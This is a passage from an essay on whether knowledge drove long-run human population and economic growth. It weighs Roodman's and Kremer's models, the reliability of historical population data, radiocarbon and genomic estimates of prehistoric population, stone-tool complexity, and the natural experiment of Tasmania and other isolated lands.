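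The estimate of B is not very sensitive to errors in the ancient data. When Roodman scaled the earliest figures up or down by a factor of almost three, with smaller adjustments for later ones, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. The starting date has a large effect on the fitted model's probability that an economy would never take off. That probability is 98% for an economy starting in 1 million BC, when he includes Deevey's figures back to that date, but less than one in a billion when he starts in 10,000 BC. Roodman prefers the later start, partly because language may have changed how growth worked.

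When Roodman runs the fitted model forward many times from 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But when the model predicts each figure from the one before, output is increasingly high relative to the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and increasingly low since 1960. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. That is a mild surprise on its own, but a run of errors in the same direction suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than an ordinary random shock. The model also fits income per person much worse than it fits total output. Its estimate of B for world income per person is 1.7, and a typical simulated history reaches infinite income by 6600 BC.

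### How good the population data are

All of these fits depend on McEvedy and Jones's population atlas. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) concludes that for most countries the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. The evidence for Burma consists of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but the atlas gives populations back to 400 BC. It gives Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and it shows the populations of 35% of countries exactly doubling between AD 1 and 1000.

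Some of these errors would cancel out in a world total if McEvedy and Jones had made them independently. But copying growth rates from one country to its neighbours spreads the same error across a region. Estimates of the world total rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement offers little reassurance because authors have borrowed from one another, and McEvedy and Jones say that they kept their totals close to earlier ones.

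Guinnane's most damaging point for the study of growth is that McEvedy and Jones often inferred population from the economy. Where they had no counts, they estimated how many people a place's kind of economy could support. If they gave a region more people because it had better farming, their figures are not evidence that better farming led to more people.

Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors should hide his result instead of creating it, because if an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He thought systematic bias was the greater danger, but that McEvedy and Jones had assumed either bursts of growth followed by plateaus or steady exponential growth, and both assumptions would bias the estimates against his result.

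That defence is weakest for AD 1. McEvedy and Jones justified a total 100 million below the accepted one for AD 1000 partly by saying that it fitted better on "the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. Whether growth sped up during the farming era depends largely on the population in AD 1. If it was 255 million instead of 170 million, growth was about 0.042% a year before AD 1 and 0.047% from then until 1600, so it hardly sped up. If it was 340 million, growth slowed. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, gives a margin of error of 75% in either direction for AD 1.

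In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel questions even earlier figures. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before. Even taking the data at face value, he finds no clear acceleration before 1700. His estimate of the exponent, which plays the same role as Roodman's B, has a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes both steady exponential growth and acceleration almost as strong as Roodman's, so the data up to 1700 do little to distinguish between them. Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution is at least as consistent with the evidence. He also suspects that growth in earlier eras was less regular than an exponential curve.

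The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Garfinkel that the data for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration, but he did not accept that this favoured separate eras. He argued that a model with three exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits badly after 1500, when growth kept speeding up and the data are best. If the reason for taking the model seriously is historians' sense that there were two great revolutions, he asked why that sense was more reliable than the population figures. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like one exponential curve replacing another, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had also boosted population after 1500 in a way that might never be repeated.

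Roodman replied that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong thing. Rejecting an exponent of 1 rules out Kremer's version of acceleration, but any exponent above 0 still means growth accelerates. Garfinkel agreed that this was a fair criticism. Roodman also objected that nobody can say which curve fits better without stating what kind of errors to expect, since any curve fits if the errors are large enough. He still found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes.

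The two largest increases in the population growth rate are clear despite all of these doubts. If foragers had multiplied at the later rate of 0.037% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, their numbers would have doubled about a hundred times, which is impossible. Between 1600 and 1990, population doubled about every 120 years. If it had grown that fast before 1600, when it was 545 million, there would have been fewer than 50,000 people in AD 1, which the Roman and Chinese censuses rule out. We cannot tell from these data whether growth sped up between the spread of farming and about 1500.

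### Several causes for the same curve

The shape of the curve matters less to the case for knowledge than it might seem. Kremer and Hanson both treat knowledge as the main driver, but Kremer attributes a smooth acceleration to a growing number of inventors, while Hanson attributes jumps to better ways of spreading innovations. Opponents of the knowledge claim can also accept either curve, since growing markets could produce a smooth acceleration and a change of climate could produce a jump.

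The dates only slightly narrow down the possible causes of the faster growth that came with farming. Hanson's farming mode overtakes foraging between about 4900 and 4700 BC, but by his account it must have been growing long before that. If it doubled every 909 years, it was already about a fiftieth the size of foraging in 10,000 BC. Its cause could therefore have come thousands of years before growth visibly sped up, so the warm Holocene climate and the first crops are both possible causes.

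Hanson's more specific clue for industry is that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took about a century to double. His model would lead one to look for a small, fast-growing activity whose growth rate the whole economy later matched. He calls the match weak evidence, but it is probably even weaker, because different measures of science grew at different rates. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Since he has two estimates of the doubling time for industry, 15 years and 6.3 years, some measure of science was likely to come close to one of them.

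Jones's simulation would also have produced the same curve with a larger effect of population and smaller changes in the rewards to inventors. A series for population or output has one number for each date, so we cannot tell from it how much of a rise came from more inventors, better rewards or newly settled land.

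## Radiocarbon dates and genomes as records of prehistoric population

World population totals combine farmers and foragers, so they can't show whether farming made populations grow faster. Archaeologists can compare the two groups' growth using radiocarbon dates, which cover single regions and don't require guessing how many people a way of life could support. For earlier periods, geneticists estimate population from the DNA of people alive today.

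### How dates become a population curve

Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, seeds or bone. More people leave more hearths and rubbish, so if a region has yielded many more dated remains from one century than from another, the century with more remains probably had more people.

The amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied over time, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert each measurement into calendar years. This gives a range of possible dates, some more likely than others. Researchers add up these probabilities for thousands of samples to produce a summed probability distribution, which shows only relative change in population. It can indicate that a population doubled, but not whether it grew from 5,000 to 10,000 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

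Older remains have had longer to decay or wash away, which makes population growth look faster than it was. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, correct for this with a formula in which the number of surviving remains is proportional to (t + 2,176)^−1.39, where t is their age in years. By this formula, remains from 13,000 years ago are about 42% as likely to have survived as remains from 6,000 years ago.

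Archaeologists also excavate some places and periods more than others. In their global database, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024, *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*) found many dates from southern Asia between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago but none before or after. They attributed this to patterns of research, and analysed only eight of the world's 17 regions. Calibration also adds false spikes, as Zahid and colleagues found when they simulated a steadily growing population. Some of the sharpest spikes in the curve from their actual dates, such as those around 9,500 and 12,700 years ago, fell where calibration was likely to create them.

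Even a clean radiocarbon curve misses short booms and crashes. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) drew 5,000 dates from a simulated forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, then added realistic measurement errors. The curve followed the average size of the population but showed almost none of the swings. A growth rate measured over thousands of years is therefore the growth rate of the average population size.

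### The same growth rate with and without farming

Zahid and colleagues summed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. After correcting for lost sites, they found that the population grew by 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. At that rate, it doubled about every 1,700 years and grew roughly 18-fold over the period. Without the correction, the rate is 0.053% a year. The population stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the steady trend about 90% of the time.

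Over much of the same period, people in Europe were farming or taking it up, and an earlier study of European dates had found about the same long-run rate. So had studies of Australia and of North America as a whole. If these estimates are right, the slow growth that economists associate with farming may belong to the Holocene in general. (It is about half as fast as Hanson's farming mode, which doubles every 900 years or so, but close to Kremer's average for the world between 10,000 BC and AD 1.)

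This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The North American estimate is 0.05% a year, plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, which gives doubling times from about 870 to 3,500 years. Hanson's figure falls within that range, but the range is wide. Zahid and colleagues also get 0.043% from a published series for world population and treat it as an independent check. But the compilers of that series put the error in their early figures at 100%, and such series rest largely on the kind of guesswork Guinnane criticised.

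Equal growth rates also don't show that farming had no effect. If farming had doubled Europe's population once and growth had then returned to its old pace, the average growth rate over 7,000 years would have been only 0.01 percentage points higher. We cannot tell from summed radiocarbon dates whether Europe was more densely populated than Wyoming, and that difference in density matters more for total output.

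Two studies provide direct evidence of such a boost. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared radiocarbon dates with the share of young people among the skeletons in European cemeteries, which is higher when women have more children. Both indicated faster growth after farming arrived. In Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models of radiocarbon dates* (2021) reports a considerable shift in the growth rate on the island of Kyushu about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming. The paper fits growth models directly to the dates and allows for calibration and sampling errors, which avoids some of the problems of summing dates.

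Zahid and colleagues accept that farming may have caused temporary booms. They cite an estimate that women had two more children each after the change from foraging to farming, but argue that deaths must soon have risen to match. By their calculation, a population with the death rates of modern foragers grows by 0.04% a year if women have an average of 4.11 children. At 4.15 children, the growth rate doubles. Something must have kept births and deaths closely balanced for thousands of years. They suggest the global climate or human biology, because populations grew at similar rates on several continents.

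Neither explains continued growth very well. Biology may limit how fast people can multiply, but that limit is far above 0.04%. A stable climate would let a population rise to a new level and stay there, unless the climate kept improving or people kept finding ways to get more from the land.

Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, give knowledge a larger role in explaining the same result. In their view, the warmer, wetter and steadier climate of the Holocene favored living on plants, and both foragers and farmers were slowly developing diets with more plants. Farming could eventually support much faster growth, but its effect is hard to detect until the middle of the Holocene, thousands of years after the first crops. This account explains both why the growth rates were similar and why growth continued. However, Zahid and colleagues measured neither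 diets nor techniques, so their data cannot show that foragers were improving their use of plants. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson also describe the farmers in the comparison as living in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, though the data came from Europe.

### Climate and innovation as substitutes

To separate climate from knowledge, researchers need a model that includes both. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth with an application to Central West Argentina*, start with a population p that changes each year by

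rp − Sp²/K

Here r is the fastest rate at which people can multiply, S is the burden of living and working together, and K is the productivity of the resources they use. K is the sum of a climate term and an "infrastructure" term (tools, fields and irrigation), adjusted for people's effect on their resources. A better climate and better irrigation therefore raise K in the same way. Population can grow for thousands of years because the climate improves, because techniques improve, or because one improves by more than the other deteriorates, but growth stops if neither improves.

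In the model, people have some innovations available but adopt them only when crowding lowers population growth below a rate they will tolerate, much as Boserup argued. Each adoption starts a new wave of growth. If people can't tell that they are becoming worse off until growth has stopped, only a period of bad climate makes them change.

Freeman and colleagues tested some of the model's predictions in Central West Argentina, where people took up farming to varying degrees over the last 3,000 years. They compared radiocarbon dates with climate records and with chemical traces of diet in human bones. Population expanded more consistently where diets changed, and the researchers concluded that innovations in food production and social organisation drove the growth. This is better evidence for the role of knowledge than a population curve alone, because the bones show what people ate whether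 or not the population was growing. But the study covers only one region, and Freeman and colleagues call their test preliminary. Diets may also have changed only because people ran short of the food they preferred.

Lima and colleagues make a broader claim, that growing populations and better technology reinforced each other on every inhabited continent, among foragers and farmers alike. They date the main expansion in each region as follows:

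| Region | Rise begins (years ago) | Main statistical break (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 |
| South America | 7,200 to 6,800 | 4,500 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 |

Dates this far apart seem to count against a single worldwide change in climate as the cause. But Lima and colleagues looked for a break in a straight-line trend. A population that grows by a steady percentage follows a curve that keeps getting steeper, so their test could find a break even if the growth rate never changed.

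Within each expansion they found waves of growth that lasted 365 years on average. They fitted these waves with an equation in which the growth rate is R − cN − w/N, where N is population and R, c and w are constants. The last term makes the growth rate rise as a small population gets bigger, which they attribute to cooperation and innovation. The middle term lowers it as people compete for resources. The equation fitted nearly every wave, but this is weak support for the theory. They had picked out uninterrupted stretches of growth, and any smooth rise from a low point to a peak starts and ends with a growth rate near zero and is faster in between, whatever caused it.

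The analysis also contains no measure of technology. Lima and colleagues rely on separate accounts of each region, and the timing of technological change matches population growth better in some regions than in others. Australians changed how they hunted and produced food around 4,200 years ago, close to when the population there began to expand. In West Africa, the population began to rise about 6,600 years ago, but the new stone tools the paper mentions are only said to have appeared by 5,000 years ago.

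The best evidence that climate affected population concerns shorter swings. Wirtz, Antunes and colleagues (2024), in *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, used 178,833 radiocarbon dates from between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. They found cycles of boom and bust on all six inhabited continents, typically lasting four to eight centuries. In Europe, the rises and falls of population growth around its trend matched those of climate stability 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The stability of the climate mattered much more than whether it was warm or cold, wet or dry.

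However, a model that used only Europe's own earlier growth, with no climate data, matched the cycles 77% of the time. Overcrowding, as well as bad harvests, may have turned booms into busts. Wirtz and colleagues also removed the long-run trend before making these comparisons, so their results don't explain why the population grew many times larger over the period.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that forager populations cannot grow over the long run unless their environment becomes more productive. Their simulation cannot show this because it does not include technology. As Freeman and colleagues point out, differences in technology and social organisation affect population density even in the same climate. Better nets or a way to make acorns edible would let a valley feed more foragers even if the environment stayed the same.

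### The forager population paradox

Foragers whom anthropologists have studied in the past century multiply much too fast to be typical of prehistory. In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox* (2019), Gurven and Davison compiled birth and death rates for ten small-scale societies. The five hunter-gatherer societies grew by an average of 1.1% a year, ranging from 0.2% among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa to 2.6% among the Ache of Paraguay. At 1% a year, a population of a hundred would reach 7.5 billion in less than two thousand years.

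Tallavaara and Jørgensen found similar growth rates in tax records of the Sámi, who were still mainly hunter-gatherers in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Scandinavia, so such fast growth may not depend on modern medicine and peace. Sámi numbers grew by 1% to 3% a year in good periods and then crashed. One crash, between 1577 and 1590, came during a war between Russia and Sweden. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and Sámi communities at the time complained of hunger and a shortage of game.

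Gurven and Davison calculated what would reduce each society's long-run population growth to zero. Fewer births alone could not realistically do it. The average woman in the ten societies would have to have fewer than four children instead of six, and only seven of 75 comparable societies without modern birth control have averages that low. If births stayed the same, life expectancy would have to fall from 35 years to about 21 on average, and in the fastest-growing societies to below 20, which is lower than in any known human population. In most cases, ordinary good and bad years would have to vary 20 to 50 times as much as these societies differ from one another.

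Catastrophes alone would have to be implausibly common to keep long-run population growth near zero. In the worst kind that Gurven and Davison modelled, child mortality rises fivefold and adult mortality twentyfold for a year. The average hunter-gatherer population would need one every 21 years, and the Ache would need one every seven. People in several of the fast-growing societies remember nothing like this.

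A combination works better. If women had five children on average and death rates were 20% higher, one such catastrophe every 120 years would keep the population from growing in the long run. Each would be about as deadly as the epidemics that followed contact with outsiders in Amazonia, which killed roughly 30% of a population within a few years. Prehistoric populations would then have grown for long periods between sharp falls. The model shows that catastrophes could have prevented long-run growth, but it includes no limit on food or land, so it cannot show that they mattered more than overcrowding.

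This makes slow population growth harder to interpret. Suppose a group grows by 1% a year for a century and then suffers a crash. If the crash kills 63% of its members, the group ends the century no larger than it began. If it kills 61.5%, the group's long-run growth rate is 0.04% a year, the same as in prehistoric Wyoming and Colorado. A slightly calmer climate, better food storage or an alliance with neighbours who share food in bad years could each make that difference. If disasters kept foragers well below the number their land could feed, they might also have learned a good deal without it leading to a larger population.

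### What genomes add

Radiocarbon dates become scarce and unreliable at ages well short of 50,000 years, so researchers depend on genetics for most of the foraging era. Each person has two copies of most stretches of DNA, one from each parent, and the copies' lines of descent eventually meet in a single ancestor. N breeding people carry 2N copies, so the chance that two lines meet in any one generation is 1 in 2N. Mutations accumulate at a roughly known rate, so the number of differences between two copies indicates how long ago their lines met. If an unusually large number of lines met in the same period, the population was probably small then.

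Genetic methods estimate the "effective" population, which is roughly the number of breeding people in an idealised population that would produce the same genetic pattern. It is usually far below the number of people alive. A divided population can also look larger than it was, because lines of descent traced back in separate groups cannot meet in a common ancestor while the groups are apart.

Genetic estimates show no steady growth. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population throughout most of modern-human demographic history* (2014) estimates from 14 genomes that the effective population fell between 2 million and 500,000 years ago and recovered by 200,000 years ago. It fell again between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, to 74% of its peak among the ancestors of the Khoisan of southern Africa and to 9% among those of Europeans. Some of these rises and falls may not be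 real changes in population size. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* (2020) suggests that ancient divisions within Africa may explain one apparent rise, and treats a much older bottleneck as a probable artifact.

In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied a new method called FitCoal to 3,154 genomes and concluded that our ancestors had dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. They pointed to a gap in the fossil record at about the same time. But Chris Stringer, who reviewed the paper, noted in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that several sites show people living in that period.

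FitCoal works from a summary of the genomes that counts the genetic variants at each frequency, from rare to common. Very different population histories can produce almost the same summary. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, constructed a history with only a mild decline that matched the summary about as well as the bottleneck did. When they ran FitCoal on data from this milder history, it wrongly inferred a severe bottleneck, while two other methods recovered roughly the right answer. Deng and colleagues also noted that Hu and colleagues had found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others, although these populations shared ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with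 the bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without it.

In July 2026 the original team defended its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They checked FitCoal against ten billion simulations and found it far more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used for their milder history. When they simulated a real bottleneck, FitCoal detected it and mushi did not. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), they also found no significant difference between African and non-African populations. This answers one objection, but the claim remains doubtful because the main complaint was that FitCoal might find false bottlenecks, and detecting a real one doesn't rule that out.

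A more complicated history is also possible. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) found that a model with two ancestral populations that separated and later mixed fits genomes better than a model with a single population. They also infer a sharp bottleneck, but only in one of the two populations, after the split.

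The dispute matters for Hanson's foraging mode, which has a single doubling time of about 230,000 years. If our ancestors numbered about 1,280 as late as 813,000 years ago, the population must have doubled about every 69,000 years after that to reach 4 million by 10,000 BC. The true doubling time would be somewhat longer, because the 1,280 counts only people who were breeding. Even without the bottleneck, the genetic evidence suggests long declines and recoveries, and the foragers of the last century could double their numbers within a lifetime. Hanson's figure is an average over these ups and downs, so it gives little reason to think that foragers' techniques improved at a steady rate.

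## Forager tools and isolated peoples

Stone tools are the only form of knowledge that archaeologists can trace through the whole foraging era without inferring it from population size. They show that foragers accumulated techniques. It is harder to tell whether those techniques increased forager populations, and some of the best evidence comes from peoples isolated by the sea.

### Three million years of stone tools

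A toolmaker shapes stone by striking flakes off it, and archaeologists can reconstruct the steps from the scars and waste flakes. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, collected published reconstructions from 100 sites, dating from 3.3 million years ago to the nineteenth century. For each site, they recorded which of 33 techniques the toolmakers had used, such as striking the stone with a hard hammer or heating it first so that it flakes more easily. A method that combines more techniques counts as more complex.

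A fairly complex method isn't necessarily evidence of cumulative culture, since one person might be able to invent it alone. To find out how complex tools can get without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked at tools made by other primates and at toolmaking experiments, some with inexperienced people and some with random flaking. These involved no more than about six techniques. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the figures for the archaeological record:

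| Period | Techniques per method |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, and perhaps earlier. The date depends a good deal on the method; in his 2022 dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige had compared 1,197 collections of tools with a similar baseline and arrived at about 2 million years ago. Counting techniques also does not measure how toolmakers organise them. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) reports that making Acheulean tools, such as the handaxes that first appeared about 1.75 million years ago, involves more levels of nested steps than making the earlier, simpler Oldowan flakes.

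The oldest tools may have needed no tradition. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, found that capuchin monkeys in Brazil make sharp stone flakes by accident when they crack nuts. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that people had ever forgotten how to make tools. But the record would also have no such gaps if people could easily reinvent the tools. Late Acheulean tools would be harder to reinvent, because people today need long practice to make them even with a teacher, as *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) points out.

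Some of the rise after 600,000 years ago could come from uneven sampling. Most of the sites are only a few thousand years old, and a period with more sites tends to have a higher top score. Large collections of tools are also more likely to include traces of a rare technique. However, the lowest score also rose, from 1 to 5, and a larger sample should have lowered it. Other technologies also point to real progress, since people were making wooden spears, digging sticks and wooden structures by 400,000 years ago at the latest.

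None of this evidence shows how much more food people got. A method with 18 techniques need not be three times as productive as one with six, and the most important tools may have been made of hide, wood or fibre, which rarely survive. The population estimates also don't follow the tools very closely. People in southern Africa made finely worked stone points about 75,000 years ago, when genetic estimates suggest the human population was shrinking. Foragers evidently accumulated knowledge, but the stone record cannot show that their numbers grew because of it.

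### New land and local know-how

Foragers had other techniques besides warm Arctic clothing that opened new land. Sea separated Australia from Asia even when ice-age sea levels were at their lowest, so the first Australians must have crossed by water. People could also live in more places once they learned to soak, grind or cook plants that were otherwise poisonous.

These skills could be elaborate. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America, made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. They also sewed capes and leggings from animal skins, wove seal nets from hide, and travelled in bark canoes.

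Where settlers needed both the land and new skills, Kremer's formula would attribute the whole increase in population to the land, and attributing it all to the skills would be just as arbitrary. The relative importance of land and skills differs from case to case. *Homo erectus* spread into Eurasia about 1.8 million years ago, when toolmaking was only beginning to exceed what an untrained person can manage, so that expansion probably depended little on accumulated technique. Tasmania's first settlers could walk there from Australia about 34,000 years ago because the ice age had lowered the sea, but they probably needed to know how to make warm clothing to survive the coldest millennia that followed.

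The fate of stranded explorers helps show how much local knowledge was worth. Henrich discusses several cases in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1848 the 105 surviving members of John Franklin's naval expedition abandoned their ships in the ice near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. All died in a region where Inuit had lived for generations on seals, caribou and fish. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared properly, and probably did not know the full method. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

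The explorers were as intelligent as the local people and had far more equipment, so these cases separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of genes and capital. The comparisons are imperfect, because a hundred sailors arriving together need more game than a few families who can spread out, and because writers tend to choose expeditions that ended in disaster. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, know-how still had a large effect on how many people a landscape could feed. The cases don't show how quickly people had built up that know-how.

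### Genes and culture

For most of the foraging era, human bodies changed along with human tools. The archaeologist Alastair Key reviews the evidence in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026). Around 2 million years ago, *Homo erectus* had a larger brain, smaller teeth and a smaller gut than earlier species. Its frontal lobes took on a more modern form some time after 1.7 million years ago. Brain shapes like ours appeared in the Middle Pleistocene, about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago.

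Culture could have caused some of these changes. Experiments show that cutting or pounding food greatly reduces the work of chewing. Once people routinely did this, big teeth and jaw muscles were less of an advantage. A richer diet also requires less gut to digest, which may have freed energy for a larger brain. A larger brain may in turn have made more complicated ways of finding food possible. Cooking would have had similar effects. Convincing evidence that some people cooked dates back about 780,000 years, though the practice may be much older.

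A hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that stabilises the middle of the hand against heavy loads. The projection may have allowed people to use large Acheulean tools, or generations of using such tools may have favored people who had it. Key thinks the present evidence is not enough to tell which came first.

Brain scans make this kind of feedback more plausible. In one study that Key describes, people with stronger connections in a particular brain region were better at making Acheulean tools, and learning to make stone tools changed the structure of the learners' brains. Natural selection could therefore have favored people who learned the craft easily, but scans of living people cannot show that it did. Key describes several of the feedback loops in the review as conjecture, and no ancient DNA is old enough to test most of them.

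If better brains made people better at inventing and copying, genetic evolution may have set the pace of technical progress for a very long time, even though people got their extra food by using better techniques. The jump in tool complexity around 600,000 years ago came in the same broad period as the change in brain shape, so its timing does not favor genes over culture. The possible role of genes is a problem for the claim that knowledge drove growth from the start, but a smaller one for the last 100,000 years or so, when people who were biologically much like us used very different tools in different places. Those differences are easier to study where groups lost contact with one another.

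### Lands cut off after the Ice Age

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, then had almost no contact until after 1492. Kremer uses this separation as a natural experiment. The regions had started with similar techniques, and he assumes they had similar population densities, so the larger regions had more people. If more people produce more ideas, techniques should have improved fastest in the largest region.

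By 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Next came Australia, whose people were foragers, and then Tasmania, whose foragers lacked many of the mainland's tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, because there are 24 ways to rank them. Kremer puts the chance at 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

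He also tried to predict population density. He assumed that every region began with 0.0307 people per square kilometre and equally good land, then chose the level of inventiveness that made the prediction match the Old World's actual density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
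| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | none given |

The model correctly implies that Australia and Tasmania would stay close to their starting density. But it predicts that the population of the Americas would less than double in 11,500 years, whereas on the same starting assumption the real population grew almost twelvefold. Kremer says his figure for the Americas is at the low end of the estimates, and a higher one would widen the gap. When he assumes a larger population in 10,000 BC and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the predicted density rises to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, which is still too low.

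Even the match for the Old World is fragile. It requires each extra billion people to raise the annual population growth rate by 3.35 percentage points, about seven times as much as Kremer found in his data on world population. With that value, his formula makes the Old World's population infinite in the 1570s. A starting density 1% higher would make it infinite before 1500. Kremer acknowledges that the results are sensitive to the starting conditions and that he needed "heroic assumptions" to make the calculation.

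The ranking is better evidence than the predicted densities, but it rests on only five cases, one of them an island that was uninhabited by 1500. The density estimates for Tasmania and Australia also overlap. Kremer argues that Tasmania would rank lower if one counted only good land, because more than half of Australia is desert. The 1-in-24 figure is the chance of a coincidence, so it does not rule out that the ranking reflects something else that comes with a large area.

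The best-known alternative explanation is in the geographer Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). Diamond argued that Eurasia had far more wild plants and large animals that people could domesticate, and that crops spread easily along its east–west axis because places at the same latitude have similar seasons. The Americas had fewer such species, and Australia had hardly any. A bigger landmass is likely to have more species, so Diamond's explanation predicts much the same order as Kremer's without relying on the number of inventors.

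Domesticable species cannot explain why Tasmanians had fewer tools than mainland Australians, however, since neither group farmed. Kremer points out that Diamond himself attributed that difference to Tasmania's small population. Contact with others seems to have mattered even over short distances. Britain fell behind Europe after the sea separated them around 5500 BC, and immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Kremer's comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that peoples gained from sharing knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the number of inventors determined how fast each continent grew.

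### What happened in Tasmania

When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had most of the same tools and hundreds more. Some of the difference arose because Tasmanians had lost tools they once used. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool about 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from the Tasmanian archaeological record at about the same time, although some archaeologists suspect that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals.

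Henrich explains the losses by the small number of people from whom each Tasmanian could learn. In his model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or experiment. The average skill z changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much copies vary. The best copy is likely to be better in a larger group, so the next generation has a better example to follow. If the group is too small, skill declines until people are left with something easier to learn.

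The minimum group size depends on the ratio of α to β, which is higher for skills that are hard to copy. A ratio of 7 requires about 600 learners, and a ratio of 8 requires about 1,700. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had around 800, so on these figures a skill with a ratio of 7 would keep improving while one with a ratio of 8 decayed. That fits the archaeology in one respect, because Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer while bone tools were disappearing.

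Population has a much weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's theory. Doubling the number of learners adds the same amount to Δz whether it takes them from 500 to 1,000 or from 1 million to 2 million. In Kremer's simplest model, each doubling of the population doubles the growth rate of technology. Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, his model gives little support to the idea that population growth accelerated progress across whole continents.

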